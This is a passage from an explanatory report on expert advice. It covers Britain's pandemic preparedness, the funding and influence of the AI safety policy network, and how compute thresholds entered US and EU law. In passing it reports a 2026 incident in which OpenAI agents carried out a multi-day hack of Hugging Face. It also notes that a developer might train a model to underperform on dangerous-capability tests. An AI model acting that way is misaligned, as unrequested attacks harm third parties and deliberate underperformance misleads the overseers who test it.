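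Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. More than 950 people spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, when the virus had already spread widely, so nobody could practise stopping it. Cygnus tested whether Britain could carry out its plan, on the assumption that the plan was right.

Exercise Cygnus found that Britain could not cope with a severe pandemic. In February 2017 ministers asked for work on "more radical measures" to control transmission, but officials left this out of the work plan they drew up in April. The board in charge of the work did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while many civil servants were preparing for a possible no-deal Brexit. In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was still incomplete. Hallett judged that the board would have missed its deadline even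 without the Brexit work.

### Experts who answered the questions they were asked

Several committees advised the health department on infectious disease, mostly by responding to specific requests. Peter Horby, who chaired the committee on new respiratory viruses (NERVTAG) from 2018, said the department largely determined what the committee discussed and did not encourage members to look further. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on NERVTAG, said the department's tasks filled the agenda and left no time for "the unexpected". Andrew Pollard, who chaired the vaccination committee, knew of no request to plan for pandemics other than influenza, although his members had the expertise.

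Barclay also admitted that she had assumed other groups were discussing the topics that hers did not. Nobody was responsible for checking this between emergencies. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which coordinated the scientists during a crisis, usually met only after one had begun.

The committees consisted mainly of biomedical scientists. An economist or a specialist in education might have asked what would happen if schools closed, but the advisory system had no comparable place for them. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, said it would have been very surprising for a scientific committee to raise anything as drastic as a lockdown unless a senior politician had asked.

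In Haas's account, experts gain power by telling politicians which problems and options to consider. In Britain this was almost reversed, because officials chose the problems and the experts' answers then lent authority to that choice. Jonathan Van-Tam, who chaired NERVTAG before Horby, defended this arrangement, saying that a government committee should keep to its brief. Whitty preferred to leave about a fifth of a committee's time for questions the government had not asked, and Hallett agreed with him.

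Some advisers raised concerns without being asked. In October 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister, David Cameron, that departments used the risk assessment unevenly when deciding how to prevent emergencies. He raised the point with officials twice in 2014, and told the Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". Walport held the most senior scientific post in government and had access to the prime minister, but did not get the change he wanted.

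### A second opinion from abroad

Foreign experts mostly reinforced the British view. Hallett notes that experts throughout the Western world considered pandemic influenza the greatest large-scale health threat. In 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced the first Global Health Security Index. It ranked Britain second in the world for preparedness, behind the United States, and first for its ability to respond rapidly to an epidemic and limit its spread. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* describes how they scored 195 countries on 140 questions about matters such as laboratories, emergency plans and the health system.

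The ranking soon looked wrong. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* compared it with Covid-19 cases in June 2020 and found that the United States and Britain were among the worst-hit countries. New Zealand and Vietnam had done better than their scores implied, and Taiwan, one of the most successful places, was not in the index. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* based its conclusion on the countries of the OECD, most of which are rich. By 2022, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests had found that the index did not predict how well countries fared, and several had found more deaths in countries with higher scores.

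That last result is hard to take at face value, because being well prepared should not make a disease deadlier. High-scoring countries tend to have older populations, who were more likely to die of Covid-19. They are also better at detecting disease, which the index measures, so they probably counted more of their cases and deaths. The index's defenders can also point out that it was meant to help countries find their weaknesses, and that its makers warned in 2019 that no country was fully prepared. It measured the capabilities a country had available and could not show whether leaders would use them in time.

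This is a reasonable defence of the index as a checklist, but not of how people used the ranking. Hancock said he had been assured that Britain was among the best-placed countries in the world, and he regarded the World Health Organization, which agreed, as an authoritative source. As with the banks' risk models, a widely accepted measure made a shared assumption look like independent confirmation. Officials checking the British plan against foreign opinion would have learned more from South Korea than from the index.

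### Groupthink or a reasonable bet?

Many witnesses blamed groupthink, among them Cameron, Whitty, the former health secretary Jeremy Hunt and Sally Davies, chief medical officer from 2010 to 2019. This diagnosis is convenient for people who were in charge because it spreads the blame over everyone. Hallett accepted that groupthink was part of the explanation, but added that the word only describes an outcome and that its cause still has to be explained. She found groupthink among officials and ministers as well as scientists.

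Two witnesses rejected the diagnosis: Jenny Harries, the head of the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, an expert on public health institutions. Kirchhelle was worried by how well people had known about the weaknesses before the pandemic. The exercises support him. Officials had repeatedly identified shortages of hospital capacity and protective equipment but failed to fix them.

The influenza assumption fits the idea of groupthink better. Davies could not recall any debate about including other kinds of pandemic in the 2011 strategy. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England from 2012 to 2020, said that nobody, including the health secretary, had ever discussed the need for a mass response with him. The ministers, the agency and the committees shared a blind spot, because all of them lacked the same warning.

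The advisers have a good reply to part of this criticism. Influenza caused three pandemics in the twentieth century, and officials used that record to estimate a 3 per cent chance of another in any year. Whitty still considers it the biggest predictable pandemic threat. Jimmy Whitworth and Charlotte Hammer, experts on disease surveillance, told the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably expect Britain to be fully prepared for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen, and Hallett agreed. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergencies secretariat, said her staff lacked the capacity to plan for many different pandemics. Spare laboratories and hospital beds are also expensive, and ministers set the budgets.

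But the fact that influenza was the likeliest threat did not justify Britain in preparing for almost nothing else on that scale. Coronaviruses had caused three of the four large outbreaks since 2000 that stopped short of a pandemic, and Whitworth himself said that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. The argument about budgets is weaker still. Ministers would be responsible if they had refused to pay for mass testing, but if Selbie is right, nobody had asked them to. They could have raised the question themselves, and Hunt accepted that he and his colleagues had not tried hard enough to challenge the consensus.

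### Red teams

Hallett's main remedy for groupthink was the regular use of "red teams", which look for flaws in a plan and the evidence behind it. She wanted the British governments to recruit these teams from outside the civil service, because outsiders are less attached to its assumptions and have less to fear from criticising them. She also wanted some members to have no expertise in the subject.

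An episode from Exercise Cygnus shows why a non-expert might help. Officials asked Hunt to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives overall. He refused, and the government then developed new procedures for such decisions. Oliver Letwin, the minister responsible for resilience under Cameron, said he could not sensibly have overruled the scientists but should have asked whether they were answering the right questions.

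Red teams are no guarantee, however. "Challenge groups" with some of the same features had already helped with the risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019, but the gap between the two disease scenarios remained in all three. Hallett found evidence that some of these groups, like the scientific committees, had narrow briefs and little say in what they examined. A red team therefore needs to choose at least some of its own questions. It also needs someone in power to act on its answers, which Walport did not have.

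In January 2025 the UK Government (2025) said it broadly agreed with Hallett's recommendations. It promised to strengthen the red teams at the centre of government and clarify how departments should use them. But Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* pointed out that the government had not mentioned bringing in outsiders, the main point of the proposal. The government also announced a national pandemic exercise for autumn 2025, but did not commit to holding one every three years, which Hallett had asked for.

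When the UK Government (2025) updated its progress list that June, it marked the recommendation on regular reports to parliament as closed, but not the one on red teams. It has since set up a public dashboard to track all the Inquiry's recommendations. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) page links to the dashboard and was last revised on 27 November 2026. Bereaved families decided to keep their own record, and explained in Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Why we’ve launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* that getting an inquiry had never been their end goal, and that what mattered was whether it led to changes.

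## The network of researchers and think tanks that advises governments on AI

The specialists who advise governments on advanced AI started work years before most ministers had questions about it, whereas Britain's pandemic advisers mostly answered questions that officials put to them. The AI specialists work in a loose network of think tanks, university centres, fellowship programmes and research groups, and many of them fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. More than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety now passes through Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

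### Who belongs to the network

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at the University of Oxford in 2018 and became an independent non-profit in 2021. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in Washington in 2019. RAND, where several of the nuclear arms controllers had worked, also took up AI policy, as did the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy opened in Washington in 2023.

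Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) traced much of the American branch to Open Philanthropy, whose money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before it launched and $42 million more in 2021, which together made up nearly all of the centre's funding. In the spring of 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million to study the risks of advanced AI and $10 million to study biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants.

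Matheny had been CSET's founding director and then oversaw policy on technology and national security in the Biden White House. In September 2023 he also joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that helps choose the directors of the AI company Anthropic. In four years he had worked for two of the funder's largest grantees and the American government, and had helped oversee a company that the government might regulate.

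Many people in the network have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Its members took an interest in AI early because they thought even a small chance of a catastrophe deserved attention. Others have no connection with the movement and came from defence, law or computer science.

### Who pays for it

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and training rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and will likely exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

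Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares the main funders as of 1 November. The shares below come from adding up its estimates.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coefficient Giving** | $409 million | $1 billion | 54% |
| **OpenAI Foundation** | None | $250 million | 13% |
| **Longview Philanthropy** | $60 million | $200 million | 11% |
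| **Macroscopic** | $30 million | $100 million | 5% |
| **Astralis Foundation** | Unknown | $100 million | 5% |
| **Survival and Flourishing Fund** | $35 million | $64 million | 3% |
| **Seven smaller funders** | $32 million | $138 million | 7% |

Coefficient's share was about 72 per cent in 2025, so the field is becoming less dependent on it even as its own giving grows. The figures are rough because Manifund counts some money twice when funders give to one another, and its 2025 figure for Coefficient covers slightly different grants from those in Coefficient's own figure. The totals also include much work that has little to do with advising governments. For example, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for technical alignment research.

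There are fewer separate sources of money than there are funders. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million recommended in its main 2026 round. However, Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025.

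The funding of FAR.AI, a research organisation, shows how the funders overlap. FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, CSET, Schmidt Sciences and a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. This base of support is narrower than it looks, because Coefficient was also CSET's largest donor when Politico investigated. The Forum's member companies also develop the systems that AI safety researchers study.

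### How advice reaches officials

The most direct channel in Washington is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical specialists in government and think tanks and pays their salaries. A 1970 law lets non-profits do this. Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Politico found that by the autumn of 2023, three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for companies that build advanced AI, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the defence, homeland security and state departments.

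Experts also approached Congress themselves. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed several policy groups a detailed licensing plan that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman explained that the plan was unfinished. Alstott later testified to a Senate panel about existential risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said such testimony had underscored his fright about AI.

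Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows should not work on subjects in which their backers have policy interests. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in selecting or placing fellows. But Open Philanthropy had written, in a document last updated in August 2022, that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though they did not need to share any particular worldview.

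The senators' offices said that their own staff supervised the fellows and that the senators made the decisions. That is probably true, but the fellows could still do a lot to set the agenda. Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked. Showing that the fellows changed a bill would require comparing its drafts, or comparing offices with fellows to similar offices without them.

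Think tanks are an effective way to get expert advice to policymakers in Washington, even without fellows. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) examined about two million policy documents from 1998 to 2021. Among policy documents that drew on scientific research, government bodies cited those from think tanks more often than those from other government bodies or international organisations. Congressional committees also tended to cite think tanks that leaned towards the party in control. The data cover all subjects and end before most AI legislation, and a citation does not prove that a report changed anyone's mind.

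In London, members of the network moved into government. By 2023, according to Politico, researchers with ties to effective altruism who worked on long-term risks largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. People have since moved from government to the network too. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was previously chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million, has backing from Schmidt Sciences and another funder on Manifund's list, as well as from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

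The European Commission created a more formal channel by assembling 52 experts from universities, civil society and industry to write ethics guidelines for AI. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reported that the commissioner Margrethe Vestager had strongly indicated that the coming regulation would build on their work. The group was much broader than the network of people worried about catastrophe. That network now also supports its own specialists in European law, through the Astralis Foundation's funding of the EU team at the Institute for Law & AI.

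### How the community forms its beliefs

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, studied AI safety as a culture with its own ways of producing knowledge. The colleagues were Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. Their 2024 study analysed four kinds of activity through which the community recruits people and settles what it believes:

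1. Web forums and career advice draw people in and direct them towards jobs in AI companies, universities and policy organisations.
2. Forecasts of AI progress give members a shared sense of how urgent the problem is.
3. Research papers turn the community's concerns into technical problems.
4. Prize competitions reward outsiders for working on those problems.

These activities reinforce one another. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a student who joins a campus group, reads about superintelligence, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the forums. The student then notices that the same community has shaped most of their important life decisions. Many academic fields recruit similarly, and we cannot tell from the study how unusual this community is because it deliberately excluded parallel groups such as AI ethics researchers.

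The study calls the group an epistemic community but uses a looser definition than Haas's, requiring only shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. All four kinds of activity also take place mainly inside the community, so they are good evidence of how members come to agree but much weaker evidence that a government acted on that agreement. The authors thought the community's members had spread so widely through industry, universities and policy organisations that their influence would continue.

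The community had already survived the loss of a large donor. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, supported a large new fund for such work, but within a year the exchange was bankrupt and the fund had closed. Members kept working, which suggests that they did not hold their beliefs merely because that donor paid them.

### Does it meet Haas's definition?

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher and himself a member of this community, thought the framework fitted AI researchers well because they met five conditions that Cross associates with persuasive experts. The issue was uncertain and politically prominent. The researchers had access to decision makers, and the subject was technical enough to supply respected data. They had joined the debate before its terms were fixed, and they were more cohesive than their opponents. He expected their opportunity for influence to shrink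 as the subject became less new and more political.

The community Belfield described was much broader than today's AI policy network. It included the Google employees who opposed a Pentagon contract, campaigners against autonomous weapons, and researchers on fairness and bias. Belfield cited sceptics who doubted that the people working on military AI were cohesive enough to repeat what the arms controllers did for the ABM Treaty. He conceded that the people working on military AI had not obtained a ban on autonomous weapons, but pointed out that they had put the subject on the international agenda. The sceptics were right to worry about cohesion, because three years later some of the most prominent critics of the catastrophe-focused network were researchers on bias and other present harms, whom Belfield had counted as part of the same community.

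Haas's four criteria fit the narrower network unevenly.

**Principled beliefs.** Most members want to prevent a catastrophe from AI, and many give great weight to future generations. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that people in the field do not use "AI safety" to mean any project aimed at reducing AI's harms, partly because they tend to describe their goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. But members do not all want the same future. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, which received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, has since written that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

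**Causal beliefs.** The network agrees more strongly here. Joe Carlsmith led an Open Philanthropy team that investigated the beliefs behind its spending on AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he recalls an early summary of the hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." That is, very capable systems may arrive within years, improve quickly, transform the world, and escape human control or help people do great harm. Most of the network accepts some version of this, with widely differing probabilities. The funder was conscientious in studying the theory that justified its grants, but an outside critic would have had less reason to reach a convenient answer.

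The network fits the definition of an epistemic community least well on shared tests of validity. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim, though nine openly discussed remaining risks or uncertainties. One person did the coding, and with so few papers the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28 per cent. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related criticism, that researchers who built their own intellectual world outside universities may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks.

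The network's theory is easier to test than the arms controllers' was, because researchers can experiment on existing systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents carried out a several-day hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that his colleagues had predicted such things many years ago. The episode supports their claim that AI agents can do serious harm that nobody asked for, but it doesn't establish how a much more capable system would behave.

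Nearly everyone in the network wants governments to understand and oversee the most capable models, but members disagree about how. In 2023 Matheny and Scharre argued for licences, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them because they looked "like picking winners". Tallinn signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, and his funding priorities still include speed limits and off-switches. Others doubt that a pause would hold, or prefer to make AI companies safer from inside, as Carlsmith did when he joined one.

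Open models are another point of dispute. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can study the model, but the developer cannot withdraw it if criminals find a use for it. In a 2023 GovAI report, Elizabeth Seger and her colleagues argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release this way. Many technical safety researchers nevertheless depend on open models, because companies seldom let outsiders look inside closed ones.

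The arms controllers also disagreed about their final goal but still had a joint programme. By that standard, the core of the AI network is an epistemic community, though its tests of validity are weaker than the ozone scientists' were. The wider group of grantees is not, since CNAS, for example, takes no institutional position on policy, and some of CSET's researchers emphasise present harms. Coefficient's list of grants is therefore a poor guide to who shares the theory.

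### What the measurements show

The papers that policymakers cite may show whether a small group dominates scientific advice on AI. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) traced 230,737 scientific papers that intergovernmental organisations cited between 2015 and 2023. It sorted the papers into 23 subjects and calculated the smallest share of cited authors who accounted for 30 per cent of the cited papers in each. That share was 3.5 per cent in data science and AI, compared with 0.62 per cent, or 258 people, in climate modelling.

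They then mapped co-authorship among the 300 most cited authors in each field. The climate modellers formed one tight cluster, but the AI authors had no clear core. The leading AI authors still worked together more than chance would predict, though much less visibly than those in climate science.

Such clusters matter because connections seem to help papers get cited in policy documents. The researchers matched climate papers by leading authors with others on nearly identical topics, and found that policy documents cited 50 per cent of the leading authors' papers and 28 per cent of the others. The leading authors' papers may also have been better, and matching by topic does not control for quality.

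The result is evidence against the idea that a few scientists control what international bodies read about AI. It is much weaker evidence about the policy network, because the data don't record a fellow briefing a senator, a think tank sending a memo to a minister, or a shared funder. The category also covers data science in general, and the period ends in 2023, when the network's influence on governments was only becoming visible.

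Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested whether expertise gets politicians' attention. In a field experiment published in 2023, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators. Some messages offered expert information about AI and others told a story. Stories engaged the legislators about as well as expertise did. Because the messages were randomly assigned, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any citation count. But the experiment measured responses such as clicking on a link, not votes on bills. It also tested single emails, whereas a fellow can talk to a senator's staff for a year.

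AI companies also try to set the agenda. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of industry influence on American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda setting, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The interviewees worried mostly that companies would obtain weak rules or none.

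These counts record the beliefs of informed people, a group that did not include the companies. They do not show that regulators were captured, because Wei and colleagues use that term only when industry influence produces a policy that harms the public. The study also helps to compare the network with industry lobbying. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry organisations had hired 85 per cent of them.

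### Does it crowd out present harms?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on existential danger would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the network's concerns "speculative science fiction". He feared that Congress would pass one AI law, then lose interest and never address what that law had left out.

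RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time, and Levine said that Open Philanthropy also funded people who did not share its concerns. The spokesman is right about analysts, but Venkatasubramanian's argument was about the attention of Congress, and a senator's office with one adviser on AI has less capacity to cover both.

Raji also argued that licensing, the network's favourite remedy, would entrench the few companies that could afford to comply. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare their smaller rivals, whose systems are less dangerous. The effect depends largely on the threshold a law sets and how quickly ordinary models reach it. A licence that applied only to the few most expensive models would work largely as Levine described, at least until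 smaller firms could build similar models.

The evidence for crowding out is suggestive at best. Politico showed that people worried about catastrophe had excellent access, but nobody has shown that Congress would have passed a privacy or discrimination law without them. People focused on present harms also had access. Venkatasubramanian co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and Raji attended a Senate forum on AI in 2023. They seem to belong to a rival community, which the IMF's economists lacked. Crowding out would be a serious danger if that community lost its access or funding, because governments would then hear mainly one account of what could go wrong.

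### Does it depend on the companies it watches?

The network's financial ties to AI companies go back to 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. In 2021 Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic, in which Moskovitz took part. By 2023 Open Philanthropy's head of AI governance grants, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario, who runs the company.

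Levine said that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He said it was misguided to think that money motivated the funders or their grantees. Moskovitz pledged to return any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. The pledge counters the suspicion that he wanted to get richer, but a charity that expects the profit still gains when the company does well.

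In 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit to avoid profiting personally, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They have not disclosed the non-profit's name, so outsiders cannot check whether it funds any of the network's work. In October 2026 Coefficient said that when it invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. This protects its policy grants from the influence of its own investments, but it does not cover money from donors who made their fortunes at AI companies.

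Philanthropists may soon have a great deal of money from AI to give away. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the opening price. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion. Berger estimated that American philanthropy would gain about $40 billion a year if both companies listed and the new donors gave away a tenth of their assets annually.

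Most of this will go to other causes, but even a small part would transform AI safety. Five per cent of Berger's $40 billion would be $2 billion a year, more than all the funders in Manifund's list expect to give in 2026.

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their market value. Suppose a donor holds $10 billion of Anthropic shares and gives away a tenth of their value each year. A research group then finds a dangerous flaw, a government delays the company's next model, and the shares fall by 30 per cent. The donor's annual budget falls from $1 billion to $700 million, and the group that found the flaw may be among those that lose a grant.

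No single group is likely to suppress a finding for this reason, since it would bear only a small share of the loss. A more realistic worry is selection of which groups get funded. Donors who have spent years at an AI company will naturally admire research that seems sensible to people there, and groups that want to halt the company's work may get less money without anyone intending to punish them. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks the movement is already too close to the companies. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, suspects the opposite bias, that Anthropic's allies are paying for warnings about AI. Both could be right if the donors favour warnings about AI in general but are lenient towards one company.

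Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and has said he does not expect it to dominate the new giving. Anthropic has promised not to use its fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, though that does not obviously rule out grants to a think tank. The Astralis Foundation is stricter and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. It expects to reach about $100 million this year, a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit, so a funder can refuse such donations and still operate on a useful scale.

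The best argument for the present arrangement is that without it there might have been no scrutiny at all. One of the two outside groups OpenAI chose to investigate the Hugging Face attack was Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. Berger said such a group would not exist without philanthropy and government institutes had found it hard to keep staff. He also expected regulators to hire some of these specialists later.

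Public money could pay for similar work. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government and funding that does not come from industry, and Zwetsloot told Politico he hoped that programmes like Horizon would one day be unnecessary. Governments have some time to act before the new fortunes arrive, because many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The largest part of the network's money still comes from a fortune made at Facebook.

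## How a computing threshold became law in several places

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which an AI model's developer has extra legal duties, such as notifying the government or testing the model for dangerous abilities. Members of the AI policy network were proposing such thresholds by the summer of 2023. Within two and a half years, an American executive order, the European Union's AI Act and laws in California and New York had included them.

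Training computation has since become a poorer guide to what a model can do. If the researchers overlooked that possibility, their influence spread one mistake to several governments, but if they warned of it, the governments that adopted the threshold bear more of the responsibility.

### Counting the operations

Developers measure training computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The standard estimate is:

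training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about:

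6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly four times the European threshold of 10²⁵ but well under the American one of 10²⁶.

*Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, by ORCG, a research group on global catastrophic risks, describes a second method. This method multiplies the speed of the chips by the training time and by the share of their capacity that the developer used, usually 30 to 40 per cent. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculated in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At 35 per cent of that speed, a developer would need about 15,000 chips for ten weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations. A company that rents out chips can check this figure without seeing the model.

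### Why the number appealed to regulators

Legislators wanted to regulate dangerous models before anyone had built them, so they could not rely on testing for danger. Developers plan large training runs carefully and know roughly how much computation each will take before it starts. A government can therefore require developers to protect a model against theft during training.

The amount of computation used in training also tracked a model's ability fairly well. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regular relationships between this computation and the model's error at tasks such as predicting the next word. Models with lower error tended to be more capable. A developer who cut computation to stay under a threshold would normally get a weaker model, whereas one who wanted a model to fail a test of dangerous abilities might train it to do badly on that test.

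A high threshold would spare universities and most start-ups, because few organisations could afford a training run that exceeded it. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a final training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million, and a tenth of that for 10²⁵. Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that five to ten American firms were building the most advanced systems.

Heim and Koessler nevertheless called computation a "very crude proxy for risk". Computation correlates with a model's error, error with its abilities, and abilities with the risk it poses, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8 and nothing else connected the four quantities, the correlation between computation and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51.

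They therefore wanted governments to use a threshold only as a first filter. Developers above it would have to notify the authorities and test their models, and the results would help determine which safeguards they needed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) took the same position.

### From an appendix to an executive order

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), first released that July, was the fullest early proposal. Its 24 authors worked at GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several universities and think tanks. They recommended safety standards, a register of advanced AI development and some means of enforcement, possibly licences.

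The main text defined frontier models by their potential for severe harm, a definition the authors admitted was too imprecise for a law. In an appendix, they considered alternatives but made no definite recommendation. One "simple approach" was to cover any broadly capable model trained with more than some amount of computation, "for example" 10²⁶ FLOP.

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the models from theft and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order also defined the models it was concerned with by their abilities, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains. The thresholds were to apply only until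 the commerce secretary set better technical conditions.

The matching number suggests, but does not prove, that officials had read the researchers' work. The revised version of *Frontier AI Regulation* that contains the figure dates from 7 November, eight days after the order. Officials could also have reached 10²⁶ themselves, since it was the first power of ten above the computing used to train the largest known models. The evidence of personal influence is more direct. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order, including its reporting requirements.

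Very few people produced the research behind the idea. Heim and Koessler listed only four earlier works that suggested training thresholds or discussed computation as a way to govern AI. Heim had co-written three of them, and the fourth, *Frontier AI Regulation*, thanked him for his help. Heim and Koessler published their own defence of thresholds in 2024, after the American order and the political agreement on the European law, so it cannot have been a source for either.

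### A lower line in Europe

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for an AI law had no chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the member states' governments added one during negotiations. Under the final text, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from attack.

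A developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its training data and number of users. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that even high-impact capabilities should not qualify a model without evidence of systemic risk. Otherwise, a very advanced model would qualify even if its safeguards were nearly perfect.

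The American order and the European law used the same kind of trigger, but the European threshold was ten times lower. By mid-2024, several models had probably crossed the European threshold, but none had officially crossed the American one. Neither government explained its figure, so the network's influence on the European figure is an inference from timing and similarity. There is stronger evidence that the network influenced the general method, because its researchers had promoted that method publicly and few others had.

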